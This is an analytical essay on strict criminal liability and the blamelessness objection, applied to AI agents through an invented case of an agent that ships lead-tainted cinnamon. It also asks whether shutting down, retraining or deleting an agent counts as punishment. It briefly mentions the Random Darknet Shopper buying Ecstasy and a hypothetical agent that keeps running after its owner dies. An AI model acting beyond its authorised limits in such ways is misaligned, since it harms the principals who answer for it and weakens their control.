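# Strict Liability, Blameless Punishment and AI Agents

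## Strict-liability offences and AI agents

A court can convict someone of a strict-liability offence without proof of fault. If the offence is selling impure food, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant sold the food and that it was impure, but not that the defendant knew this, or even that a more careful seller would have known. English courts began to accept such convictions for petty regulatory offences in the mid-nineteenth century, and critics have long objected that they punish people who did nothing blameworthy. That objection now also arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions on someone's behalf. An agent that orders goods, files forms or drives a car can do what a strict-liability offence forbids, but courts do not fine or imprison agents, so any penalty falls on a person or company behind the agent.

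### The prohibited act and the guilty mind

Most crimes have two parts. The first is the prohibited act, or *actus reus*, such as taking another person's property or discharging waste into a river. The second is the guilty mind, or *mens rea*. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a survey written for the US Congress, describes this as a mental element sufficient to warrant punishment. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella from a restaurant, believing it is her own, has done the act without the guilty mind, so she has not committed theft.

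A person's mind can be guilty to different degrees. Suppose a trader sells ground cinnamon that contains lead chromate, a poisonous yellow pigment that improves the colour and adds weight. If he mixed the pigment in himself to cheat his customers, he acted with intention. If he bought the spice ready mixed and knew what was in it, he acted with knowledge. If he only suspected that it contained the pigment but sold it anyway, he was reckless. If he suspected nothing but a reasonable trader would have, he was negligent. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US legislatures, uses much the same four grades of fault. All four are forms of culpability, the fault that makes someone deserve blame.

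Suppose the trader bought from a reputable supplier, read the laboratory certificate and sent off samples as often as anyone in the trade does, but the lead still got through. The prosecution can prove a strict-liability offence without proving any lapse on his part. Some of these offences allow a due-diligence defence, under which he escapes liability if he proves that he took all reasonable care. If an offence does not allow this defence, liability is absolute.

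Liability is strict if at least one element of an offence requires no proof of fault, though the defendant's state of mind may still matter for the other elements. For example, a Canadian fish company was charged with possessing undersized lobsters. It knew it had about 60,000 pounds of lobsters on its premises but did not know that some were too small, and the prosecution did not have to prove that it knew.

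### Three classes of offence

The lobster case left Canadian judges unsure what defence a defendant could raise against such a charge. The Supreme Court of Canada settled the question in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a company, Cherokee Disposal, to get rid of its refuse. Cherokee buried freshwater springs beside a creek, piled garbage on top to within twenty feet of the creek, and polluted the water. After a court convicted the company, the city was then tried under an Ontario statute that forbade anyone to discharge harmful material into water or to "cause" or "permit" its discharge. One judge acquitted the city, another convicted it, a third court quashed the conviction, and a fourth ordered a new trial. They disagreed partly over what state of mind the offence required.

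Justice Dickson, writing for the whole Court, thought judges had wrongly assumed they had to choose between requiring full proof of a guilty mind and allowing no defence at all. He set out three classes of offence.

- For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a positive state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Mere negligence is not enough.
- For offences of strict liability, the prosecution proves only the prohibited act, beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant can then avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that he took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent.
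- For offences of absolute liability, proof of the act settles the matter, and a defendant who was free of fault gains nothing by showing it.

Canadian lawyers use "strict liability" only for offences where the accused can avoid conviction by proving due diligence. English and American lawyers often use it for absolute liability too, where that defence is unavailable. This report uses the wider sense and treats absolute liability as the harshest form of strict liability.

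In a speeding case that Dickson discussed, the outcome depended on how the offence was classified. The driver had relied on his speedometer, which a police test at the scene found was not working properly. One Ontario court set his conviction aside because he had made an honest and reasonable mistake. The province's Court of Appeal restored it because it treated speeding as an offence of absolute liability. Dickson remarked that the Court of Appeal had given no reasons for this classification, and he set out a test for later cases. Regulatory offences fall into the middle category by default. They belong to the first only if the statute uses a word such as "wilfully" or "knowingly", and to the third, absolute liability, only if the legislature has made clear that guilt follows from the act alone. To decide whether it has, courts should consider the overall pattern of the regulations, their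 subject matter, the importance of the penalty and the precision of the language.

The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment also matters to anyone who acts through others, because the court declined to extend vicarious liability to strict-liability offences. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's act because of the relationship between them. It allows an injured pedestrian to sue a delivery company over its driver's carelessness, for example. Under the judgment, when an employee commits the prohibited act, the employer's liability depends on its own diligence, meaning whether it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make the system work. In a corporation, the people who direct it must have exercised that diligence.

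Dickson also held that who committed the prohibited act depends on control, and much less on what the contract calls the parties. A householder who pays for rubbish collection has probably not caused or permitted pollution if the collector tips the load into a river. A large corporation that hands its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced local contractor is in a different position, and a city, which can supervise its contractors and pass by-laws, "cannot slough off responsibility by contracting out the work." The Court ordered a new trial because nobody had yet considered whether Sault Ste. Marie had taken reasonable care.

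### Where these offences occur, and what follows from a breach

Dickson's examples of regulatory offences were traffic infractions, sales of impure food, breaches of the liquor laws and pollution. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* describes strict-liability crimes as a limited category that mostly involves dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances, on the theory that anyone who handles them has notice that regulation is likely. The American category also includes food and drug offences. *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, a briefing by the law firm Dynamis LLP, gives misbranding as its example, and the US Supreme Court upheld strict-liability convictions of company presidents for such offences in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975).

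It is hard to say how common such offences are. The Heritage Foundation's *Without Intent Revisited* cites an earlier study by the foundation and an association of defence lawyers, which examined 446 criminal offences proposed by members of one US Congress. The researchers judged that 57 percent lacked an adequate guilty-mind requirement. Both organisations campaign on the issue, and the 57 percent may include offences that have a requirement the researchers considered too weak, so the figure does not measure strict liability as such.

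A breach can have three different legal consequences, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about strict liability. A criminal conviction publicly condemns the offender and can bring a fine or, for some offences, prison. The Ontario water statute allowed up to a year in prison for a repeat offence. A civil penalty also takes money from the offender for the state, but without a conviction. Damages go to the person who was harmed and are meant to compensate for a loss. Criminal convictions and civil penalties can require different levels of fault. In US economic sanctions, for example, the Treasury can impose a civil penalty on an exporter who unknowingly dealt with a blacklisted party, but a criminal conviction under the main sanctions statute requires proof that the breach was wilful.

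American policy has recently relied on the same distinction. In an executive order on regulatory crimes, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, the White House (2025) repeated the Supreme Court's remark that strict-liability offences are "generally disfavored" and told federal agencies to consider civil enforcement in place of prosecution. The order also requires extra review of any proposed new strict-liability offence. The objection to punishing the blameless is strongest against convictions, weaker against civil penalties, and very weak against a duty to compensate.

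### AI agents and their principals

Some definitions of an AI agent are more demanding than others. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues define it as a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, though they concede that a legal definition would have to be less demanding. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a definition closer to ordinary usage, in which an agent is a system that pursues complex goals with independent planning and acts directly, online or in the physical world. This broader definition is enough here, and it includes driverless cars. An agent's principals are the people or companies that it acts for or that answer for it. They may be its user, the deployer that runs it as a service, or the developer that built it.

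The 2025 article proposes that developers build "law-following" AI agents, which would refuse illegal orders, and illegal means of carrying out lawful orders, even when breaking the law would benefit the principal. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these with an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. One obstacle is that the law now places duties on persons, including companies, but not on AI systems. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that telling an AI system to follow the law is for now a bit like telling a cow to. The article would therefore have the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which bear duties whether or not they have any rights. It argues most firmly for law-following agents in high-stakes settings such as government, and it gives the central parts of criminal,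 constitutional and tort law much higher priority than niche regulation. It leaves open how much legal risk an agent may run and which other laws it should have to obey, and those other laws include many strict-liability offences.

Until a legislature adopts the idea, "the agent broke the law" can only be shorthand for "the agent did something that would have been illegal if a human had done it." O'Keefe expects this shorthand to work less well as agents begin to act in ways that no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Most crimes also raise the question of whether an AI system can intend or know anything. A strict-liability offence avoids much of this difficulty because its key element, such as the food being adulterated, requires no matching state of mind.

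A criminal statute sets a conduct rule for people to follow and a penalty rule for officials to apply. "Do not ship adulterated food" is a conduct rule, and a developer could build an agent to comply with it. "Whoever ships adulterated food is liable to a fine" is a penalty rule, which sets out whom officials should penalise and how much. As the law stands, officials can apply the penalty rule only to the principals, and that may be unfair to them. The workshop proceedings mention the case of an AI system that uses criminal means to carry out an innocent command, where it would be unjust to hold the principal fully responsible.

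### A consignment of cinnamon

In this invented example, Maria Keane owns a small wholesale business that sells spices and dry goods to local shops. She has handed her purchasing and dispatch to an AI agent called Porter, which chooses suppliers, reads their certificates, places orders, books carriers and sends the goods on. Keane is Porter's user. Crateworks, the deployer, is a software firm that runs the service for small food traders and sets Porter's default checks. Harrow Labs, the developer, trained the model Porter runs on.

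Porter buys forty cases of ground cinnamon and ships them to Keane's customers. The supplier's laboratory certificate is in order, but an inspector tests a jar in one of the shops and finds lead. The statute makes it an offence to ship adulterated food and requires no proof of fault. Keane never saw the cinnamon, and nobody at Crateworks or Harrow Labs knew about the order.

The blamelessness objection is the claim that strict criminal liability is unjust because it punishes people who are not culpable. If prosecutors charge Keane and the court fines her, her conviction would seem to fit the objection, though her case differs from older ones in a way that might matter. The agent, Porter, did the shipping, and nobody proposes to punish Porter. Keane, Crateworks and Harrow Labs acted earlier and indirectly, when they chose the agent, set its checks or built it, and it is not obvious that all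 of them did so without fault.

Keane may also want to plead the reasonable-care excuse, that no reasonable care could have prevented the violation. A court might well accept this from a trader with one tired clerk and a stack of invoices. But Porter, her AI agent, does not get tired. It could have compared the certificate with every earlier one from the same supplier, written to the laboratory that issued it and ordered a second test, and then done the same for each later consignment. Keane may therefore struggle to argue that more care would have been useless, because Porter could always have checked once more.

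## The objection to punishing people who are not at fault

If a court convicts Keane over the cinnamon, she can raise the blamelessness objection. She would have plenty of company: *Strict Liability*, an encyclopedia entry on these offences, reports that commentators have criticised them almost unanimously. The objection has four steps:

1. A criminal conviction imposes hardship on a person and condemns her.
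2. It is just to treat someone this way only if she is culpable.
3. Strict-liability offences allow courts to convict people who are not culpable.
4. So strict-liability offences are unjust, at least when courts convict such people.

Few people dispute that a conviction brings hardship and condemnation, although a small traffic fine brings little of either. Strict liability also lets courts convict the blameless, almost by definition. Some defenders of strict rules rely on how often courts actually do so, but most of the dispute is over the claim that courts should convict only the culpable. Philosophers have defended this claim on three grounds, and it matters which one a critic has in mind because they protect slightly different groups of people.

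### Desert, opportunity and truth

Retributivists think that punishment should match what the offender deserves, but Simons (1997), in *When is Strict Criminal Liability Just?*, points out that they disagree about what makes someone deserve it. Strict liability presents little difficulty if people deserve punishment for the harm they cause. But if they deserve it for their culpability in causing harm, a court that convicts a blameless seller gives her a punishment she does not deserve, however much the conviction benefits public health. People can accept this without thinking that the state should make wrongdoers suffer for its own sake. They need only think that desert sets an upper limit on punishment, and that the limit for a blameless person is zero. Hasnas (2018) reaches the same conclusion because he holds that the purpose of criminal law is to punish and that punishment requires blameworthy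 conduct.

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to strict liability on grounds of fairness. He called it "odious" because the people we punish should have had, when they acted, the normal capacity to do what the law requires (quoted in Kelman, *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law*, 1981). He had in mind the ordinary protest that "he could not have helped it". This objection does not depend on any view about what wrongdoers deserve. Someone who thinks the only point of punishment is to reduce crime can still think that people should have a fair chance to avoid punishment by choosing to obey the law.

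The American philosopher Joel Feinberg was more concerned with what a punishment expresses. In *Doing and Deserving* (1970), he distinguished punishments from mere penalties. Football referees, business firms and traffic courts penalise people every day for things they could not help, and this troubles few people. Feinberg thought imprisonment was different because in modern times it has come to symbolise public reprobation, and he found it odd and offensive to direct reprobation at conduct that everyone admits was faultless. The philosopher R. A. Duff has a fuller theory along these lines, in which punishment communicates deserved censure to an offender. On such a view, a court that convicts a blameless person falsely tells her and everyone else that she deserves censure.

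### The farmer and the milk train

The English case *Parker v Alder* (1899) is a good test of these grounds because the court assumed that the defendant had done nothing wrong. A farmer had agreed to deliver milk to a buyer at a London railway station. The milk was pure when he put it on the train, but somebody adulterated it on the way without his knowledge, and he was charged with selling it. The High Court held that he was guilty. Lord Russell, the Chief Justice, was willing to assume that the farmer was morally innocent and could not have protected the milk in transit, but he thought that acquitting him would make it too easy for others to evade the food laws.

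If people deserve punishment only when they are at fault, the farmer did not deserve a conviction. Even someone who thinks people deserve punishment for the harm they cause might hesitate to convict the farmer, because the stranger on the railway contributed more to the harm.

Hart's appeal to fair opportunity leads to the same answer, but only because Lord Russell assumed that the farmer could not have prevented the offence. If the farmer could have locked his churns for a few pence, he would have had an opportunity to avoid it, even if no other farmer locked churns and nobody would have called him careless for leaving his open. His objection to punishment based on fair opportunity would then be weaker, while his objection based on desert would be as strong as before.

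Whether the conviction falsely condemned the farmer depends on how people understood it. Strictly, it recorded only that he had sold adulterated milk, which was legally true because he was to deliver the milk in London. But adulterating milk was a familiar fraud, and his neighbours may well have taken him for a cheat. If Parliament had made the sanction a civil penalty, and the public had understood it as one, Feinberg's complaint would largely have disappeared, though the farmer would still have had to pay for something he could not prevent.

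### The choice to enter a regulated trade

One defence of strict liability is that the farmer chose to sell milk. Richard Wasserstrom, an American philosopher and lawyer, developed this defence in *Strict Liability in the Criminal Law* (1960). He suggested reading strict-liability statutes as legislative judgments that people who intentionally engage in certain activities must answer for certain results. Someone who does not want to bear that risk can choose another trade.

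The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way when it upheld a company president's conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Burger conceded that the duties of food executives were demanding and "perhaps onerous", but said they were no more than the public could expect of people who voluntarily took positions of authority in businesses that affect its health. He added that the food and drug statute does not require what is objectively impossible. That qualification might have helped the farmer in *Parker v Alder*, who the English court assumed was powerless.

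This defence partly meets Hart's concern, because a dairy farmer knows that the law regulates milk and could have stayed out of the business. It answers the other two grounds much less well, because selling milk is not a wrong. Simons endorses a reply by the legal scholar Philip Johnson, who argued that the ability to stay out of a business does little to justify punishing a defendant who is not at fault. Johnson's reason was that the law is meant to encourage productive activity, so it should not punish people in that activity who take all reasonable steps to comply.

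Simons gives an example of how little a deliberate choice may contribute to fault. A legislature that wants to prevent forest fires proposes five years in prison for anyone who causes one. When law professors complain that this is strict liability, the legislature redrafts the offence to cover anyone who knowingly carries a match in or near a forest, with the same sentence if a fire results. The new offence requires knowledge, but people have good reasons to carry matches near forests, and knowingly carrying one is nowhere near enough to deserve five years. Simons calls this fault in form but not in substance. The choice to sell milk, or to hire somebody else to carry it, is much like the choice to carry the match, because it is deliberate but not wrong.

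### Looking further back in time

Kelman thinks critics make defendants look helpless by starting the story too late. When Hart says a person could not have helped committing an offence, he is looking at the moment of the offence. The person could often have avoided it earlier by making an enquiry, installing a safeguard or declining a job.

Kelman shows that courts already move between short and long stories without explaining why. In one case, the police arrested a drunken man at home and took him out onto a public highway, where he was loud and profane. An appeal court quashed his conviction for being drunk in public because he had not gone onto the highway voluntarily. In another case, a driver had an epileptic fit at the wheel and killed people. He was unconscious when his car hit them, but the court upheld his conviction because he had chosen to drive knowing that he might have an attack.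 Kelman points out that the drunken man may also have done something earlier, such as beating his wife, that brought the police to his door, but the court never asked about this.

Larry Alexander, an American legal theorist, took the argument further in 1990. He argued that when an offence requires no fault, how far back a court looks for a voluntary act is completely arbitrary, since nearly everything an adult does can be traced to one. His main example was *State v. Baker* (1977), in which a Kansas driver was fined $10 for doing 75 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Baker said his cruise control had stuck and he could not switch it off. The court upheld his conviction, although courts in earlier cases had acquitted a driver whose brakes failed and another whose throttle broke. It reasoned that brakes and throttles are essential to a car, whereas cruise control is an optional device to which the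 driver has voluntarily delegated part of his control.

Husak and McLaughlin (1993), in *Time-Frames, Voluntary Acts, and Strict Liability*, reply that the Kansas judges were claiming that a driver cannot escape an obligation by delegating the task to a machine, not choosing a time frame. Husak and McLaughlin find that claim unconvincing. They see no reason why a driver should answer for the unforeseeable failure of an optional device if he does not have to answer for the unforeseeable failure of his brakes, and they suspect that the court decided the case wrongly. They also complain that Alexander calls the decision arbitrary but never asks whether it was right.

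Their reply works better against Alexander than against Kelman, who makes a fair point about where critics begin the story. But an earlier choice supports strict liability only if there was something wrong with that choice. The epileptic driver was at fault because he knew the danger and drove anyway. The farmer put his milk on a train, as other farmers did. If sending it unguarded had been careless, a court could have convicted him under an ordinary negligence offence. Kelman's argument therefore shows that fewer defendants are blameless than critics suppose, but it doesn't settle what courts may do to those who are.

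Kelman also has a theory about why lawyers dislike strict liability so much. He suggests that by insisting the law must never punish the faultless, they avoid asking whether people who commit ordinary intentional crimes could have helped it, given the lives they have led. He may be right about the lawyers, but it would not follow that the farmer deserved his conviction. One could just as well conclude that the law is also too harsh on people who commit intentional crimes.

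### Strict rules as a proxy for fault

A better defence starts from the difficulty of deciding who was at fault. A legislature that wants to stop shops selling alcohol to minors could forbid careless sales and leave juries to decide what counts as careless. Kelman objects that juries would be unpredictable and sometimes biased, and that if they equated reasonable care with common practice, a whole industry could escape liability by being equally lax. The legislature could instead define reasonable care in advance, but Kelman uses deliberately simple numbers to show how that can go wrong.

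Suppose each sale to a minor does $100 of harm and carries a $100 fine. A shopkeeper can check customers' ages with either System A or System B. System A suits his shop, but the legislature has approved System B, so he will not be fined if he uses B and will probably be found negligent if he uses A.

| | Cost of the system | Sales to minors | Total cost if he pays for every sale | Total cost if using B excuses him |
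|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $400 | 5 | $900 | $900 |
| System B | $600 | 10 | $1,600 | $600 |

Under strict liability the shopkeeper pays $100 for every illegal sale, so he picks System A, which costs him $900 in all. If using System B excuses him, he picks B and pays $600. But minors then buy alcohol ten times instead of five, and the total cost to everyone, including the harm, rises from $900 to $1,600. Strict liability produces the better result because the shopkeeper knows more about his shop than the legislature does and pays for his mistakes.

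Simons accepts the point about incentives but says it does not answer the retributivist, because a fine for every sale to a minor will still fall on some shopkeepers who could not reasonably have prevented the sale. But he agrees with Kelman that some apparently strict offences, such as speeding, are really negligence offences written as rules. The law could forbid negligent driving instead, but a speed limit is clearer, gives drivers better notice and leaves less to the prejudices of a jury. Most people who break the limit are driving negligently, but a few are not, such as a Minnesota driver who spilled hot coffee on himself and hit the accelerator. The court upheld his conviction even though it said he had not been negligent in bringing coffee into the car.

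A rule can even convict fewer blameless people than a vaguer standard would. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 drivers convicted of speeding were not at fault, but juries applying a law against negligent driving would make mistakes in 40 of every 1,000 convictions. A retributivist who wants to spare the blameless would then have a reason to prefer the speed limit. Simons accepts a strict rule if only a very small proportion of the people convicted under it will be blameless, and he thinks concerns about notice and bias can justify a slightly larger proportion. A law that treated anyone who caused a death as guilty of homicide would fail this test badly. Simons would also reject a ban on all sales to minors regardless of fault if, as he thinks likely, a substantial proportion of the shopkeepers convicted under it had done nothing wrong. He would accept a rule that shopkeepers must ask every customer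 for two forms of identification.

The law could keep the rule but acquit anyone who proves that she was not negligent. Simons replies that where the rule is justified, such a defence would often bring back the vagueness and bias that the rule was meant to avoid. But he thinks that many, and probably most, existing strict-liability offences are not justified in this way, and that for those a defence would ordinarily help. Israel adopted a general defence of this kind in the 1990s, under which a defendant escapes strict liability by proving that he acted without a guilty mind or negligence and did everything possible to prevent the offence.

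The argument about proportions is a good reason for a legislature to pass some strict rules, but it is less useful as an answer to a particular defendant whom everyone agrees is blameless. We may have to tolerate mistakes about who was at fault, as any system of trials does, but the farmer's conviction in *Parker v Alder* was not such a mistake, because the court convicted him on the assumption that he was innocent.

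Simons rejects another attempt to find fault in these cases, which treats strict liability as a duty to take extraordinary care. Under a well-known formula, a person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity, so greater dangers already call for greater precautions. Requiring more than the formula does means requiring precautions whose burden exceeds the risk they remove. Simons asks why it should matter that a superhuman person would have avoided the harm, if a reasonable person in the same position would have done what the defendant did.

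### Deterrence, proof and small fines

The remaining defences appeal to the benefits of strict liability. Husak and McLaughlin quote a list from Alexander (1990), which says that strict liability helps prosecutors convict more guilty people because they do not have to prove fault. It also deters people who might have offended in the hope that nobody could prove fault, leads innocent people to take extra care, and makes investigations cost less. Lord Russell's worry about evasion is a defence of the same kind, since a dishonest farmer could always say that a stranger had tampered with the milk.

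Herbert Packer, an American scholar of criminal law, thought in the 1960s that strict liability was both ineffective and unjust. He defined it as "the refusal to pay attention to a claim of mistake" (cited in Larkin 2014). He argued that someone who does not know the facts that make her conduct criminal is not deciding whether to offend, so the threat of punishment does little to deter her. If she is convicted, she bears the stigma of a crime without deserving it. But Packer's argument about deterrence overlooks the threat's effect on earlier decisions. Kelman's shopkeeper may not know that a particular customer is underage, but the fine can still affect how he decides to check ages. The threat cannot improve the behaviour of someone who has already done everything useful, but it may improve the behaviour of others who would otherwise do less.

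Husak and McLaughlin grant that the benefits on Alexander's list are weighty but still think it manifestly unjust to convict someone who was neither culpable nor negligent. This is a disagreement about values, and a utilitarian could weigh things differently. Alexander has become less favourable to strict liability offences. In *Is There a Case for Strict Liability?* (2017), he concludes that strict liability is never a proper basis for retributive punishment and is a very crude deterrent even when it carries other kinds of penalty.

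The argument from proof is right that a company knows what precautions it took and that a prosecutor often does not. This may justify a due-diligence defence with the burden of proof on the accused, as the Supreme Court of Canada adopted in *Sault Ste. Marie*. It does not justify absolute liability, under which a company can be convicted even after showing that it took all reasonable care.

Even that compromise makes Husak and McLaughlin uneasy. They suggest that a strict-liability statute might tacitly require culpability, so that a defendant could escape conviction by showing that she was not culpable. Such a law would not aim to punish the blameless. But the defendant would have to prove her innocence, whereas in an ordinary trial the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A blameless trader who had kept poor records might therefore be convicted. Husak and McLaughlin conclude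 that if justice requires the prosecution to prove culpability beyond reasonable doubt, a just legal system would have no strict-liability crimes. They leave open whether justice does require this.

Finally, defenders say that the penalties are small. The 1955 draft of the Model Penal Code treated an offence that required no fault as no more than a "violation", for which the only penalties were financial. Feinberg's distinction gives this defence some support, since a modest fine carries less reprobation than prison. But a small fine is still undeserved if the person did nothing wrong, and a criminal record can do more damage than the fine. If the state wants only the money, it can impose a civil penalty without a conviction. The penalties are also not always small, since the Ontario water statute allowed prison.

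### Executive Order 14294

The objection now has some official backing in the United States. Executive Order 14294, which President Trump signed on May 9, 2025, steers agencies towards civil enforcement of strict-liability offences and says that prosecutions should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. In the order, the White House complained that federal regulations run to more than 175,000 pages and that nobody knows how many crimes they contain.

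Much of the order is about finding out what the offences are. It gave each agency a year, until May 9, 2026, to publish a list of every regulation it can enforce with criminal penalties, with the range of penalties and the state of mind required for each. It strongly discourages prosecutions for unlisted offences. New regulations should specify a state of mind for each element of a criminal offence, and agencies have to consider adopting a default requirement for regulations that do not mention one. The order also told agencies to publish guidance within 45 days on when to refer a case for prosecution. They should consider the harm done, what the suspect stood to gain, whether she had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry, and whether she knew her conduct was unlawful.

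The order does not forbid any of these prosecutions, and it gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court. It covers crimes created by federal regulations, so it does not change strict-liability offences that Congress wrote into statutes. It also leaves out immigration enforcement and regulations on national security and defence. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) advised a month after the signing that the order's practical effects might be limited.

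The order's main complaint is also slightly different from the blamelessness objection. Its stated purpose is to keep people from becoming criminals by breaking a regulation they had no reason to know existed. The farmer in *Parker v Alder* presumably knew that selling adulterated milk was illegal, but he did not know that somebody had adulterated his. Keane, too, would know that she must not sell cinnamon with lead in it. Publishing a better list of offences would not help either of them. Requiring prosecutors to prove some fault would help, but both are food traders, and their expertise counts in favour of prosecution under the order's own criteria.

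### Who bears the penalty

The blamelessness objection concerns the person who bears the penalty. Her hardship and condemnation need a justification, and her culpability would provide one. The questions of whether she deserved the penalty, had a fair chance to avoid it or is falsely accused are also about her. No step in the argument refers to who physically did the forbidden thing.

For human offenders this seldom makes a difference, because the person who commits the act is usually the person prosecuted, as when a driver is fined for speeding. Even when an employer is involved, the employee can often be held liable too. In *Hotchin v Hindmarsh* (1891), a dairy worker who had sold watered milk argued that the authorities should have prosecuted his employers instead. The court upheld his conviction because he had handed the milk to the buyer. In *Park*, by contrast, the court held the company's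 president liable.

As the law now stands, an AI agent that carries out an offence is never the one convicted. Porter shipped the cinnamon, but a court can convict only its principals. The objection is to punishing those principals when they are not at fault, so it isn't answered by pointing out that Porter will not be punished. Porter's performance doesn't settle whether a conviction would be just, either. Keane could be blameless if Porter skipped an obvious check that she had no reason to think it would skip. Crateworks could be at fault for setting too few checks, even if Porter carried out all of them.

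## Whether anything done to an AI agent is punishment

No court can convict Porter over the cinnamon, but Crateworks could switch it off, Harrow Labs could retrain or delete the model it runs on, and the state could seize the money in its purchasing account. If any of these measures punishes Porter, the blamelessness objection might protect Porter as well as its principals.

### The definition of punishment

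Philosophers usually start from a definition that H. L. A. Hart adopted after Antony Flew and Stanley Benn had proposed earlier versions. Brown Coverdale and Wringe, in *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, call it the Hart-Benn-Flew account. Two law professors, Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use Hart's version to ask whether a state could punish an AI system. It has five conditions:

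1. Punishment involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
4. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
5. The authority that imposes it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

Many writers add a sixth condition, condemnation, following Feinberg's distinction between punishments and mere penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* also requires that punishment be intended as a burden, so a burden that is only a side effect does not count.

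The earlier definitions of punishment differ from Hart's in a way that matters for AI agents. *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment* (Benn, 1958) reports Flew's first condition as an "evil, an unpleasantness, to the victim", whereas Hart's requires only something people normally consider unpleasant. Human offenders usually meet both conditions or neither, but an agent that feels nothing would not meet Flew's and might still meet Hart's.

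In *The Justification of Punishment*, Flew (1954) wanted to settle the definition of punishment early because people in ethical arguments are tempted to produce "apparently decisive definitional jokers" later. Someone could declare, for instance, that only human beings can be punished, which would end the discussion without settling how to treat an AI agent.

### Shutdown, retraining, deletion and seizure

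Suppose Crateworks switches Porter off after the inspector's report. Human beings have done this deliberately, so the fourth condition holds. The fifth fails because Crateworks is acting as a private company, as an employer does when it suspends a clerk. A court order would satisfy the fifth condition, but the second and third would still fail. Current law treats AI as property, as Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026), so Porter has no legal duties and cannot be an offender unless a legislature changes the law.

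In 2015, Swiss police seized the Random Darknet Shopper, a shopping program made as an art project, along with its purchases. The program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online marketplace, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an exhibition. The police later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Nobody had convicted the program of anything, so the seizure was not punishment under Hart's definition. Abbott and Sarch say the same about seizing a human suspect's assets before a conviction.

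If a legislature made agents capable of offences and a court convicted Porter, any of the four measures the court ordered would meet the second to fifth conditions. The remaining questions would be whether the measure was unpleasant and whether it expressed condemnation.

Switching Porter off looks a little like imprisonment, except that Porter does not spend the time waiting, and Crateworks can restart it where it stopped. Deletion looks more like execution. But Crateworks may run copies of the same agent for other traders, and it is unclear which of them the court has convicted. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) raise this problem in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of research on the public's wish to punish AI. They also suspect that people may not see deletion as harmful, and they remark that destroying a self-driving car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of software.

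Retraining is the hardest measure to call a burden. Harrow Labs would retrain the model so that Porter checked certificates more carefully, and it would have no reason to want Porter to suffer. If punishment must be intended as a burden, retraining is repair rather than punishment.

Seizing funds is harder to classify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper suggests that a court could seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software, as maritime courts arrest ships. If a ship's owners do not appear to answer a claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. Maritime law allows this because owners are often out of reach, and nobody has to believe that the ship did wrong. Taking an agent's money to pay its victims would likewise be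 closer to damages than to punishment. In Porter's case the money belongs to Keane, so she would bear the loss.

A court could add condemnation to any of these measures by convicting Porter and announcing the measure as Porter's sentence. Without that condemnation, shutting Porter down for an offence might be exactly the same operation as shutting it down for maintenance. But the court may not be able to communicate the condemnation to Porter, as Duff's theory of punishment seems to require. Porter could process the text of the judgment, but that may not amount to understanding that it had done wrong.

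Abbott and Sarch think the unpleasantness condition is easier to meet than it looks. They point to Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, who wanted to go to prison to further his political aims. His sentence was still punishment because people normally consider prison unpleasant. But the example helps less than they suggest, because prison still took away Breivik's liberty, which matters to a human being whether or not he values it at the time. Porter may not have anything comparable to lose.

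Abbott and Sarch ask what it takes to have interests. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that a plant or animal can do well or badly by the standards of its own form of life, whether or not it feels anything. An AI agent also has functions, so on a similar view deletion might be bad for it. Feinberg denied that plants have interests, because he thought interests require desires and aims, which in turn require at least rudimentary cognition. Abbott and Sarch do not choose between the two views, but what the blamelessness objection implies for AI agents depends largely on which one is right.

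### What follows for the objection

Under present law, a court cannot punish Porter at all. This would remain true whatever a legislature did only if agents could not meet at least one condition of punishment, as they could not meet Flew's condition if they feel nothing. If Porter cannot be punished, the state would not be punishing a blameless agent, and the objection would concern only Porter's principals. But it would not follow that people may do whatever they like to Porter. Quarantine is not punishment either, and a state still needs a good reason to confine someone who is ill.

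Alternatively, a court might be able to punish Porter in form, although Porter has no interests that the sentence could set back. This would require a change in the law, and it assumes Hart's version of the first condition and something like Feinberg's view of interests. The court could then convict Porter even if Porter had made every check anyone could think of, and the conviction would not cause Porter the hardship that the objection starts from. Desert and fair opportunity would not apply either, since both protect someone who has something to lose. The complaint about false condemnation would still partly apply. By convicting Porter, the court would tell the public that Porter was at fault when it was not, and might draw attention away from a careless decision at Crateworks.

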